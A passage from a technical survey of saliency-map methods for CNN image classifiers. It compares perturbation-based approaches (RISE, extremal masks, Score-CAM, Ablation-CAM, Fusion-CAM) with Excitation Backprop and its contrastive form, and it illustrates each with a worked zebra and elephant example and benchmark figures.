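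$$L^c_i = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P_c(x \odot m_n)\, m_{n,i},$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $p$ is the average mask value, here 1/2. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, if one ignores the soft edges, this is the average probability of the class over all masks that keep pixel $i$. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Even so, some maps had a noisy background.

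With three cells there are only eight masks, so the average can be computed exactly. The elephant map is (0.02, 0.48, 0.32). This map peaks on the elephant because "elephant" has a probability of 0.909 when only the elephant's cell is visible. The grass gets 0.32, the average over all masks, because keeping or hiding it makes no difference. A cell's value is informative only relative to that average.

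RISE needs only the network's inputs and outputs. For a photograph of two birds, ResNet-50 gave "person" a probability of 39%, and the RISE map for "person" fell mostly on the left bird. Researchers still use RISE as a control. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares RISE maps from 4,000 masks with maps that use a network's internals, which tests whether access to the internals makes the maps more faithful.

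### Searching for the best mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replaced fixed and random masks with a search. A mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it, and $x_m$ is the masked picture. Their deletion version looks for a small region whose removal destroys the class score:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + P_c(x_m).$$

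The first term penalizes each deleted pixel with weight $\lambda$. A preservation version looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high. The search takes 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. It therefore uses gradients, but it recomputes them as the image changes instead of relying on the gradient at the original image.

An unrestricted search finds masks that fool the network. For a photograph of a cup, the mask had fine swirls along the rim, and for a picture with a pole, it had sharp shapes in the sky but did not cover the pole. Fong and Vedaldi made such solutions harder to reach by using a coarse 28 by 28 mask, penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and shifting the picture slightly at random. They then simplified the masks and tested them on 5,000 pictures, replacing the masked regions with a constant colour, noise or blur. All three quickly lowered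 the scores, which is reasonable evidence that most of the masks marked regions that matter and not artefacts of one kind of masking.

The mask for "chocolate sauce" unexpectedly removed a spoon and left the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi blurred each object by hand and found that the spoon mattered more to the classifier, possibly because the training pictures for that class contain more spoons than jars.

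The weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose because it trades pixels against probability, and nobody knows the right balance. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fixed the area instead. For each of six areas from 5% to 80% of the picture, they searched for the smooth mask that keeps the logit highest, then took the smallest area that matches the logit of the whole picture. At 1,600 steps per area, one map takes 9,600 forward and backward passes. For an elephant, the best 5% of the picture was the tusk. In principle no smaller region would do as well, but a step-by-step search over six sizes cannot guarantee that.

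Masking the image did not produce maps that were clearly better than Grad-CAM's at finding the right object. Fong and colleagues tested how often a map's highest point falls on an object of the target class, using PASCAL VOC images with small objects and at least two classes. With VGG16, the rate was 76.1% for extremal masks, 75.1% for RISE and 74.0% for Grad-CAM. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the highest rate at 82.3%, compared with 78.8% for RISE and 78.7% for extremal masks.

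### Using forward passes to weight channels

Score-CAM keeps the weighted sum of feature maps from Grad-CAM but gets the weights from masked pictures. For each channel, Wang and colleagues enlarge the feature map to the size of the image, rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and use the result, $H^k$, as a mask. The weight is the resulting score minus the score of a black image $x_b$:

$$\alpha^c_k = f_c(x \odot H^k) - f_c(x_b), \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

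This takes one forward pass per channel, or 512 at the last convolutional layer of VGG16.

The output $f_c$ can be the logit or the probability, and the choice strongly affects the map. For a photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat, Wang and colleagues found that the "tiger cat" map marked both animals when they used logits and only the cat when they used probabilities. The same happens in the example if darkening a cell weakens its responses in proportion. The elephant map is then (105, 22.5, 0) with logits and (0, 0.7, 0) with probabilities.

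The paper's pseudocode includes a step missing from its formula, which divides the exponential of each weight by the sum of the exponentials so that the weights add up to 1. This makes every weight positive, and if the original weights are probabilities, no new weight can be more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as large as another. In the example, the step changes the map from (0, 0.7, 0) to (5.4, 2.3, 0), which peaks on the zebra again. Score-CAM programs with and without this step can therefore produce elephant maps that peak on different animals.

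Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, remove channels instead of masking the picture. They set one feature map at a time to zero and use the relative fall in the class score as its weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{S_c - S_c^{(k)}}{S_c},$$

where $S_c^{(k)}$ is the score without channel $k$. This also takes one pass per channel, but only through the layers above the chosen one.

The elephant logit is 7 at the start. Without the stripes it is 9, without the trunk 5 and without the body 0, so the weights are

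- stripes: (7 − 9)/7 = −0.286
- trunk: (7 − 5)/7 = 0.286
- body: (7 − 0)/7 = 1

The map is then

- zebra cell: −0.286 × 6 + 0.286 × 0 + 1 × 18 = 16.3
- elephant cell: −0.286 × 0 + 0.286 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 3.9
- grass cell: 0

Ablation-CAM puts the zebra ahead of the elephant by more than four to one, compared with four to three for CAM, because it includes each channel's strength twice. In this network, removing channel $k$ lowers the logit by $w^c_k F_k$, which already includes the channel's mean response $F_k$. Multiplying this drop by the feature map includes the response again, so a strong channel such as the body gains at the expense of the others.

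Desai and Ramaswamy expected Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM to perform alike on ResNet-50, which has no stack of dense layers. When they kept only the top 20% of pixels, the class probability fell by an average of 31.01% with Ablation-CAM and 31.70% with Grad-CAM. The example suggests that the maps can still differ considerably in how they rate one object against another, which a test on the brightest pixels can miss. Ablation-CAM had a clearer advantage on VGG16, where dense layers follow. With the top 30% of pixels, the drop was 38.85% for Ablation-CAM and 43.36% for Grad-CAM. They also show pictures of a person with a bottle, a table, a horse or a bicycle for which the network's output had levelled off. Grad-CAM marked objects of both classes, while Ablation-CAM stayed closer to the object of the right class. These are only a few selected pictures, but avoiding gradients should help in cases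 like these.

The table shows how much computation each method needs and the elephant map it produces in the example, first with the logit as the output and then with the probability. Score-CAM follows its formula, without the extra step.

| Method | Passes for one map | Map from the logit | Map from the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 441 | (4, 3, 0) | (−0.86, 0.04, 0) |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | (5.5, 5, 3.5) | (0.02, 0.48, 0.32) |
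| Extremal mask of one cell | 9,600, forward and backward | keeps the zebra | keeps the elephant |
| Score-CAM | one per channel | (105, 22.5, 0) | (0, 0.7, 0) |
| Ablation-CAM | one per channel, upper layers only | (16.3, 3.9, 0) | (0, 2.8, 0) |

Every map computed from the logit favours the zebra, whereas every map computed from the probability favours the elephant. The probability maps are class-discriminative because the softmax compares each class with the others; using forward passes alone is not enough. This comparison also changes what the map means. Covering the zebra lowers the logit of "elephant" from 7 to 3 but raises its probability from 0.047 to 0.909, so the zebra's cell counts for "elephant" when measured by the logit and against it when measured by the probability.

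### Mask shapes, replacement values and unnatural pictures

Hiding part of an image always requires replacing it with something else. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region on a plain background may look like a balloon to a classifier. A blur has softer edges and adds less false evidence, but a good classifier can often recognise a small blurred region from the remaining detail and the surroundings. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version of occlusion that fills the square with random pixel values instead of grey.

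In the example, changing only the replacement value can move the peak. Suppose that a blur removes the stripes and the trunk but leaves the large bodies recognisable. Blurring the zebra then raises the elephant logit from 7 to 9, since only the stripes disappear, and blurring the elephant lowers it to 5. The occlusion map for the logit becomes (−2, 2, 0), where a grey square gave (4, 3, 0). Both maps are correct, but the blur map shows the effect of losing fine detail, while the grey-square map shows the effect of losing the whole animal.

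Sometimes the replacement value is an unintended result of preprocessing. Programs usually subtract the training set's average colour from an image before passing it to the network. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that multiplying the resulting image by a mask fills the hidden parts with the colour that zero represents after this subtraction. With the usual ImageNet settings, that colour is medium grey rather than black.

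Whether a method keeps a region or removes it also matters. *SUNY* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2023) treats keeping a region as a test of whether it is sufficient and removing it as a test of whether it is necessary. A region is sufficient if the class keeps its probability when only that region remains, and necessary if the probability falls when the region is removed. Score-CAM tests sufficiency and occlusion tests necessity. In a picture of a dog sled, SUNY found the dog sufficient and the sled necessary. The paper counts RISE as a test of necessity, but RISE does not really fit either category. When masks hide each pixel half of the time, the average score with the pixel visible and the average score with it hidden add up to the same total for every pixel, so ranking pixels by how high the first average is gives the same order as ranking them by how low the second is.

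An image classifier has usually been trained on few or no partly hidden photographs, so a drop in the score may mean that the mask removed evidence or that the network responds oddly to masked images. Fong and colleagues found that keeping only the best 15% of a porcupine photograph gave a higher score than the whole picture. The score alone doesn't show whether the rest of the picture contained evidence against "porcupine" or the mask created evidence for it.

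### Merging gradient and score-based maps

Since gradient-based and score-based maps have different weaknesses, several methods combine them. *FD-CAM* (2022) does so at the level of the channels, joining gradient weights with weights from forward passes. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, merge finished maps, by default one from Grad-CAM and one from Score-CAM:

1. Set the lowest 10% of values in the Grad-CAM map to zero, to remove background noise.
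2. Multiply the picture by each map in turn and run the network. The score minus that of a black image becomes the weight of the map.
3. Add up the two maps with these weights.
4. Weight the sum in the same way, and merge it pixel by pixel with the weighted Score-CAM map.

If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the two values at a pixel in the last step, their similarity is $s = 1 - |L_1 - L_2|$ and the result is

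$$s \max(L_1, L_2) + (1 - s)\,\frac{L_1 + L_2}{2} = \max(L_1, L_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(L_1 - L_2)^2.$$

The right-hand side shows that the rule favours the brighter map when the two disagree. Values of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.62, above their average of 0.5. The combined map will therefore usually keep a region that only one map highlights and, as with RefineCAM, a peak that both maps place on the wrong animal.

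Dekdegue and colleagues tested Fusion-CAM with ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. When they multiplied each picture by its map, the class probability fell by an average of 13.25% for Fusion-CAM, 20.13% for Score-CAM and 26.32% for Grad-CAM. Just adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps together gave a drop of 17.96%. This measure favors large maps, since a map that is bright everywhere leaves the picture unchanged and gives a drop of zero, the best possible score. Fusion-CAM's maps tend to cover more of the picture. Map size can determine which method does better in such comparisons. When Desai and Ramaswamy gave each method the same number of pixels on VGG16, Grad-CAM++ did much worse than Grad-CAM, contrary to the earlier claims for it.

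Fusion-CAM's advantage was small on the insertion and deletion scores, which depend on the order in which pixels return or disappear. It had the best insertion score, but Group-CAM, which speeds up Score-CAM by masking with groups of channels, had a better deletion score. The combined scores were 47.86 for Fusion-CAM and 47.62 for Group-CAM. A map took 4.2 seconds with Fusion-CAM, 4.0 with Score-CAM, 0.5 with Group-CAM and 0.03 with Grad-CAM. Dekdegue and colleagues assessed whether the maps separate classes only by looking at examples, so their figures are better evidence of broader object coverage than of class-specificity.

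## Top-down attention by Excitation Backprop and its contrastive form

In the zebra and elephant example, masking picked out the elephant only when the softmax had already compared it with the other classes. Zhang and colleagues built a comparison into a backward pass. Their method, Excitation Backprop, sends a fixed amount of probability down from the target class through the network's positive weights. Its contrastive form then subtracts the probability that would flow down from the opposite of that class. The idea of tracing a response back to its cause, layer by layer, comes from a model of human and primate attention.

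### Selective Tuning and its single winners

Tsotsos, Culhane and colleagues (1995), in *Modeling visual attention via selective tuning*, wanted to explain how a visual system selects one part of a scene and routes information about it through many layers of processing. Their model has a pyramid of layers, in which higher units respond to larger parts of the scene. Tsotsos, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Attending to visual motion*, describe how it selects an object:

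1. The image activates the pyramid from the bottom to the top.
2. A winner-take-all competition, which keeps the strongest response and suppresses the rest, finds the winner in the top layer. The task can bias this competition towards certain places or features.
3. The winner starts a new competition among its own inputs, and the strongest region wins.
4. The model inhibits the connections from the losing inputs.
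5. The competition continues in the layer below, until it reaches the input.

The surviving connections form a beam that leads from the top unit to the object that caused its response. Inhibiting the losers also changes the responses higher up, until the top unit responds as if the object had appeared on a blank background. Tsotsos and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated motion system with 654 grids of responses. They used a square of random noise that rotated on a background of random noise, so only its movement set it apart.

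This scheme is poorly suited to class-discriminative maps because each unit either wins or loses. In a version with one winner at each step, starting from the elephant output, the body channel wins because it contributes 7 to the logit and the trunk channel contributes 2. Within the body channel, the zebra's cell wins by 18 to 3, so the map is (1, 0, 0). The body channel also wins for "zebra", where it contributes 7 and the stripes 4, and for "horse", where it makes the only positive contribution. All three classes therefore get the same map. Selective Tuning lets several units win together if their responses are close enough, but 18 and 3 are too far apart for both cells to win.

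### Marginal winning probabilities

Zhang and colleagues kept the layer-by-layer competition but made it probabilistic, and they left the network's responses unchanged. The top-down signal is a probability distribution over the output units, usually with all of it on the target class. If unit $i$ has won in one layer, the next winner is unit $j$ in the layer below with probability

$$P(a_j \mid a_i) = \frac{\hat a_j\, w^+_{ji}}{\sum_k \hat a_k\, w^+_{ki}}, \qquad w^+_{ji} = \max(w_{ji}, 0),$$

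where $\hat a_j$ is the response of unit $j$ and $w_{ji}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $i$. The weight represents what the upper unit is looking for, and the response represents how strongly the lower unit has found it. Inputs with negative weights can't win. If no input has both a positive weight and a positive response, unit $i$ passes nothing on.

A unit can win through any of the units above it. Adding up these possibilities gives its marginal winning probability:

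$$P(a_j) = \sum_i P(a_j \mid a_i)\, P(a_i).$$

The method computes this sum exactly, one layer at a time, without sampling winners. It produces the map at a chosen layer by summing these probabilities over the channels in each cell.

In the example, the positive contributions to the elephant logit are 2 from the trunk and 7 from the body. The trunk therefore wins with probability 2/9 and the body with probability 7/9. All of the trunk's share goes to the elephant's cell. The body's share splits between the two animals in the ratio 18 to 3:

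- zebra cell: 7/9 × 18/21 = 0.667
- elephant cell: 2/9 + 7/9 × 3/21 = 0.333
- grass cell: 0

This is LayerCAM's map of (6, 3, 0) divided by 9, because both methods amount to counting the positive contributions when there is only one weighted layer above the feature maps. The zebra map is (0.909, 0.091, 0) and the horse map is (0.857, 0.143, 0). The three maps now differ, but all peak on the zebra.

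The procedure is equivalent to an absorbing Markov chain, a random process that moves between states until it reaches one that it cannot leave. Here a walker starts at an output unit, steps down one layer at a time and stops in the bottom layer. If the matrix $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between units above the bottom layer, then

$$N = I + Q + Q^2 + \cdots = (I - Q)^{-1}$$

gives the expected number of visits to each of these units from each starting point. A walker in a feedforward network never returns to a unit, so the expected number of visits is simply the probability of visiting it at all. With the top-down signal written as a row vector $p_0$, the marginal winning probabilities are $p_0 N$.

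Computing a map doesn't require building this enormous matrix, but the formula shows that the probabilities are linear in the top-down signal, so the map for a weighted sum of signals is the same weighted sum of their maps. The contrastive form depends on this property.

### The computation in each layer

Excitation Backprop assumes that a unit's response is never negative and that a stronger response means greater confidence that the unit has detected its feature. ReLU networks satisfy the first assumption by construction. Zhang and colleagues base the second on earlier studies of what individual units detect.

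The method needs the first assumption because a negative response times a positive weight would give a negative probability. For functions such as tanh, whose output has a lower limit, Zhang and colleagues propose shifting the responses before applying the rule. Their formula adds the minimum value, but it should add the absolute value of the minimum, which for tanh means adding 1 rather than −1. Subtracting the average colour also makes some pixels negative, so the method stops at a layer above the image.

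For a convolutional, dense or average pooling layer, the calculation takes five steps. The numbers are those for the linear layer in the example, with the channels in the order stripes, trunk and body:

1. Replace the negative weights with zero. The elephant's weights (−1, 2, 1) become (0, 2, 1).
2. Run the layer forwards with these weights. The responses (2, 1, 7) give 2 × 1 + 1 × 7 = 9.
3. Divide the signal from above by the result, which gives 1/9.
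4. Run the layer backwards with the same weights, which gives (0, 2/9, 1/9).
5. Multiply by the responses. The channels receive (0, 2/9, 7/9).

The average pooling layer then follows the same steps, with a weight of 1/3 for every cell. In code, the method is a small change to ordinary backpropagation. Steps 2 and 4 take most of the time, so a pass takes about twice as long as an ordinary backward pass through the same layers, though stopping early saves some time.

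ReLU and max pooling layers propagate the signal as they do in an ordinary backward pass. Local response normalisation, which some older networks use to scale each response by those of its neighbours, passes the signal back unchanged.

Later networks have layers that the 2016 paper did not cover. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.excitation_backprop*, a PyTorch implementation, passes the signal unchanged through batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each channel. At a skip connection, it splits the signal between the two branches in proportion to their values. In a ResNet, however, one branch ends in batch normalisation and can be negative. If the branches have values of −1 and 3, they receive −0.5 and 1.5 times the signal. These shares add up to 1, but they are not probabilities because one is negative, so the interpretation as a random walk no longer holds exactly.

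### Subtracting the dual unit

Zhang and colleagues found that the Excitation Backprop map for "elephant" also highlighted a zebra in the same image. To remove the zebra, they gave each output unit a dual unit with the same incoming weights but opposite signs, so the dual of "elephant" represents "non-elephant". To get the contrastive map, they subtracted the dual's map from the target's map, then set negative values to zero.

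For "elephant", the dual weights are 1 for the stripes, −2 for the trunk and −1 for the body. Only the stripes can win, so the dual map is (1, 0, 0). The whole calculation is

- signal from "elephant" to the channels: (0, 2/9, 7/9)
- signal from "non-elephant" to the channels: (1, 0, 0)
- difference: (−1, 2/9, 7/9)
- zebra cell: −1 + 7/9 × 18/21 = −0.333
- elephant cell: 2/9 + 7/9 × 3/21 = 0.333
- grass cell: 0

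Setting the negative value to zero leaves (0, 0.333, 0), which marks only the elephant.

Subtracting directly below the output gives the same result as computing two complete maps and subtracting them. If $P_0$ is the top-down signal, $P_1$ and $\bar P_1$ are the matrices of winning probabilities for the output units and their duals, and $P_2, \dots, P_{n-1}$ are those for the layers below, then

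$$P_0 P_1 P_2 \cdots P_{n-1} - P_0 \bar P_1 P_2 \cdots P_{n-1} = P_0 (P_1 - \bar P_1) P_2 \cdots P_{n-1}.$$

The lower matrices depend on the weights and on the responses to the picture, but not on the top-down signal, so both maps share them and one pass through the lower layers is enough. Truncation must come last because it is not linear. Removing the −1 directly below the output would leave the signal (0, 2/9, 7/9), which would produce the plain map again.

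Zhang and colleagues describe the subtraction as cancelling the winners that "elephant" and "non-elephant" have in common. This happens further down the network, where signals from the two units reach the same place. It cannot happen directly below the output, because every weight there is positive for one unit and negative for the other. In the example, the body channel keeps its full share of 7/9. The zebra disappears from the map because its stripes are in the same cell as its body and count against "elephant".

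The result therefore depends on the signs of the target's own weights. Facebook's notes describe the contrast as between a class and all the others, but the dual unit contains none of the other classes' weights. Suppose the weight of the stripes rises by 1 for every class, from (2, −1, −1) to (3, 0, 0). All three logits rise by 2, and the softmax probabilities stay the same. But "elephant" no longer has any negative weights, so the dual unit passes nothing down, and the contrastive map returns to (0.667, 0.333, 0), with its peak on the zebra. Subtracting the average of the zebra and horse maps would still mark the elephant.

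A real output unit has hundreds of weights of both signs, so its dual will rarely be empty. But in a softmax network, the point at which a weight changes sign is partly arbitrary. The dual is easier to justify when each class has its own yes-or-no output, because negating the logit then turns the probability of "elephant" into the probability of "not elephant". Most of the networks in the experiments below had such outputs.

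The method also marks something whenever the target and its dual both pass their full signal down and their maps differ. Each map then adds up to 1, so their difference adds up to 0 and must be positive somewhere. The contrastive map for "horse" is (0.190, 0, 0), and rescaling turns it into (1, 0, 0), as it did with Grad-CAM.

### The Pointing Game

Zhang and colleagues introduced the Pointing Game to test whether maps pick out the right object among several. The experimenter chooses a class present in the picture and computes its map. The map scores a hit if its highest point falls on any object of that class. The final score is the share of hits for each class, averaged over the classes. The game does not require the map to cover the object, and because the experimenter supplies the class, it does not test whether the network would have recognised the object.

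They used 4,952 test pictures from PASCAL VOC 2007 and 40,137 from COCO, which has 80 classes and often shows several kinds of objects in one picture. They retrained only the output layer of each of three networks trained on ImageNet. They counted any point within 15 pixels of an object as a hit, to be fairer to CAM, whose map was only 7 cells across on its shorter side. They also reported results for a difficult subset, in which the target objects cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present.

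The table shows the percentage of hits with GoogLeNet. "Centre" is a control that always points to the middle of the picture, and deconvolution is a backward pass that discards negative signals at the ReLU layers.

| Method | VOC 2007, all | VOC 2007, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
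| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation Backprop, plain | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The full VOC set is a weak test, since always pointing to the middle of the image scores 69.5%. The difficult subsets test class discrimination better because every image in them also contains an object of another class. On these subsets, plain Excitation Backprop did about as well as the gradient and CAM, so dividing the signal into probabilities did not by itself make the maps noticeably more class-specific. Subtracting the dual added 11.9 percentage points on VOC and 11.2 on COCO.

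The gains were similar with VGG16, where the score on the difficult subsets rose from 55.1% to 66.8% on VOC and from 32.5% to 44.2% on COCO. With CNN-S, an improved version of AlexNet, the contrastive map scored 78.7% on the full VOC set and the gradient scored 78.6%, but the gap was larger on COCO. With GoogLeNet, the contrastive map was the best method for 69 of COCO's 80 classes and did especially well on small objects such as ties and remote controls. These 2016 results do not include Grad-CAM, which appeared the same year. Fong and colleagues used the same pointing game in 2019 to compare Grad-CAM with masking methods.

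The layer at which the backward pass stopped made little difference to the contrastive map. Zhang and colleagues tried GoogLeNet layers with 56, 14 and 7 cells on the shorter side. The map's accuracy dropped slightly only at the coarsest layer, mainly because of the low resolution. The gradient and deconvolution maps no longer showed anything meaningful at that layer. The gradient there is the same in every cell because global average pooling follows, whereas Excitation Backprop multiplies by the responses, which differ between cells.

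### Why the subtraction needs normalisation

Subtracting a dual map does not improve gradient maps or CAM. Negating a class's weights negates its gradient, and a gradient map uses absolute values, so the map and its dual are identical and their difference is zero everywhere. In CAM, the dual is the negative of the original map, so subtracting it only doubles the map's strength. For the elephant map, this gives (12, 9, 0) − (−12, −9, 0) = (24, 18, 0). CAM's score on the difficult VOC pictures therefore stayed at 61.9%.

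Excitation Backprop avoids this because it normalises positive and negative weights separately, so that each side sums to 1. In the example, the evidence for "elephant" adds up to 9 and the evidence against it to 2. Normalisation makes the two sides equal, which greatly increases the influence of the stripes. Without normalisation in the linear layer, the difference would be (6, 3, 0) − (2, 0, 0) = (4, 3, 0), which is Grad-CAM's map and peaks on the zebra. So the contrastive map separates the animals partly by exaggerating the evidence against the target. This makes it more useful for finding the elephant but a less accurate account of what produced the logit.

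Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of normalisation on the difficult VOC images. The full contrastive method scored 70.6% here, slightly less than in the main results. When they removed normalisation from the rule and passed the contrastive signal down, the score fell to 41.6%, below the score for always pointing to the centre of the image. When they instead computed the two maps without normalisation, scaled each to sum to 1 at the end and then subtracted one from the other, the score was 58.1%.

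Even this was slightly worse than the plain map, so a poorly scaled contrast can be worse than no contrast. Without normalisation in each layer, the pass multiplies by the responses repeatedly, and strong units probably dominate both maps before the final scaling. In the example, the elephant map before subtraction would be (0.824, 0.176, 0) instead of (0.667, 0.333, 0). The difference between the two maps would still mark the elephant, but with only about half the margin.

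Deconvolution did benefit from a contrast, and its score rose from 49.4% to 67.7% when the experimenters scaled its map and the dual map to the same total before subtracting. Like Excitation Backprop, it discards negative signals during the backward pass, so its dual map is not just the original map with the sign reversed. But it needs two complete backward passes, because which signals it discards depends on where the pass starts.

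### Where the plain map does better

Contrast also removes parts of the object that the target class shares with other classes. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues used the maps to locate the main object in about 50,000 ImageNet pictures, drawing the tightest box around the pixels above a multiple of the map's mean. A box was wrong if its overlap with the true box was no more than half of the area the two boxes covered together. With GoogLeNet, the contrastive map gave a wrong box for 57.0% of pictures, compared with 38.7% for the plain map, 41.6% for the gradient and 48.1% for CAM.

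The order is almost the reverse of the Pointing Game's because a box has to cover the whole object, while the contrastive map tends to show only its most distinctive part. Lowering the threshold could not solve this. The best threshold tried for the contrastive map was zero, which means drawing the box around every positive pixel.

*STNet* (Biparva and Tsotsos, 2017) returned to the stricter selection of the original attention model. In each competition, it keeps only as many of the strongest inputs as are needed to outweigh the negative ones. In convolutional layers, it then favours a single connected region, and the surviving inputs share the signal in proportion to their contributions. On average, less than 0.3% of the units in the backward pass were active, yet the error with GoogLeNet was 38.6%, nearly the same as for plain Excitation Backprop. Most of the weaker connections therefore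 seem unnecessary for drawing a box. But the stricter selection doesn't make the map more class-specific. In the zebra and elephant picture, the body channel alone outweighs the stripes, so the map for "elephant" would again be (1, 0, 0).

In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, contrastive maps were better than plain ones for locating clothing and body parts but worse for locating people. They trained a classifier on about 6 million pictures from a stock photo site and used its maps to find the regions that phrases in image captions refer to. For each phrase, they averaged the maps of its words and ranked 500 candidate regions by how much of the map each one contained, with a penalty for size. A phrase counted as located if one of the top five regions matched it. With the contrastive map, the success rate rose from 37.7% to 47.6% for clothing and from 16.1% to 24.5% for body parts,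 but fell from 68.6% to 63.5% for people. Removing the wearer from the map makes a small item stand out, but a phrase such as "a woman" refers to the whole person, and contrast also removes the features she shares with other people.

The same thing happened in video. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to recurrent networks. The plain map's highest point fell on the person performing the action 61.5% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the contrastive map, because contrast moved the peak to things like a basketball hoop or the waves behind a surfer.

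Contrast also fails when the distinctive evidence for a class belongs to a different object. Zhang and colleagues' contrastive map marked the faucet for "sink" and the ski poles for "skis". They attribute this to how often the objects appear together. If pictures of sinks nearly always include a faucet, training does not push the classifier to learn a negative weight for faucets, so subtracting the dual unit's map does not remove the faucet. The map may well be right about what the classifier uses. Biparva and Tsotsos found the same problem and attributed it to the features the network had learned, not to the backward pass.

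When classes are very similar, the subtraction may leave too little. Castañón and Byrne, in *Visualizing and Quantifying Discriminative Features for Face Recognition*, applied the method to a VGG16 network trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities. The plain maps of 84 people nearly all highlighted the eyes and nose. These maps did identify useful pixels, since the network still recognised over 80% of faces when the lowest-ranked 70% of pixels were hidden. But they showed very little about what set one person apart from another, and the map for the actor Jared Leto looked identical to the map for "not Jared Leto".

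The small difference between two such maps can be informative. For Taylor Swift, it highlighted the lips, and for the actor Sam Waterston, the eyebrows. But the difference can also be little more than noise, and rescaling makes that noise look as strong as real evidence. The paper's supplement shows contrastive maps for a few people that highlight the corners of the picture or the clothes. Castañón and Byrne therefore developed a more robust version, truncated contrastive Excitation Backprop. It left most maps nearly unchanged and, in examples like these, moved the highlighted area back to the face.

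## Why some backward passes give nearly the same map for every class

Plain Excitation Backprop produced a different map for each of the three classes in the zebra and elephant network, although all three maps peaked on the zebra. In a deep network, its maps for different classes can look identical. Several other backward passes that run all the way to the pixels have the same problem, and researchers disagree about the cause.

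### How the passes treat a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus, who introduced occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, also described deconvolution there. They wanted to see which pattern in an image had activated a given unit. Their procedure sets all the other units in the layer to zero and repeats three steps until it reaches the pixels:

1. Unpool: return each value to the position that had the largest response. The forward pass records these positions as "switches".
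2. Rectify: set negative values to zero, because the feature maps that the procedure tries to reconstruct are never negative.
3. Filter: apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary backward pass also performs deconvolution's unpooling and filtering steps. Deconvolution therefore differs from the plain gradient only at the ReLU. The gradient passes a value back if the unit was active in the forward pass, while deconvolution passes it back if the value itself is positive.

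Guided backpropagation requires both. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had trained a network without max pooling, so it had no switches, and deconvolution produced no recognisable structure from its higher layers. Combining the two conditions gave sharp pictures. If $z$ is the unit's input in the forward pass and $g$ is the signal arriving from above, the ReLU passes on

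- gradient: $g$ if $z > 0$, otherwise 0
- deconvolution: $\max(g, 0)$
- guided backpropagation: $\max(g, 0)$ if $z > 0$, otherwise 0

| Input $z$ | Signal $g$ | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the zebra and elephant network, the signal for "elephant" in every cell of the feature maps is −1/3 for stripes, 2/3 for trunk and 1/3 for body. Guided backpropagation discards the −1/3, which is the only evidence against "elephant" in the zebra's cell. The 1/3 for body remains in that cell, as it does for "zebra" and "horse". Deconvolution also discards the −1/3, but it doesn't block signals at inactive units, so the trunk and body signals reach all three cells, including the grass.

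Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the logit itself, so that the relevance in each layer adds up to the logit. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, illustrate the difference from the gradient with a photograph of a scooter. The gradient was large on the empty street, where adding something like a motorbike would raise the score, while LRP marked the scooter. If $x_i$ is the response of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ its weight to unit $j$ in the layer above, their general rule is

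$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(x_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,$$

where $^+$ and $^-$ select the positive and negative parts. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions. As Samek and colleagues note, when the responses are never negative, this is the same algebra as the positive-weight rule of Excitation Backprop. Only the starting value differs. For "elephant", LRP starts from 7 instead of 1, which gives (4.67, 2.33, 0).

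With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the trunk and body share a relevance of 14 in the ratio 2 to 7, and the stripes receive −7. If the pooling layer divides each channel's relevance in proportion to the responses, the elephant map becomes (2.33, 4.67, 0). Keeping the negative evidence is enough to move the peak to the elephant, at least in a network this shallow.

### Maps that barely change with the class

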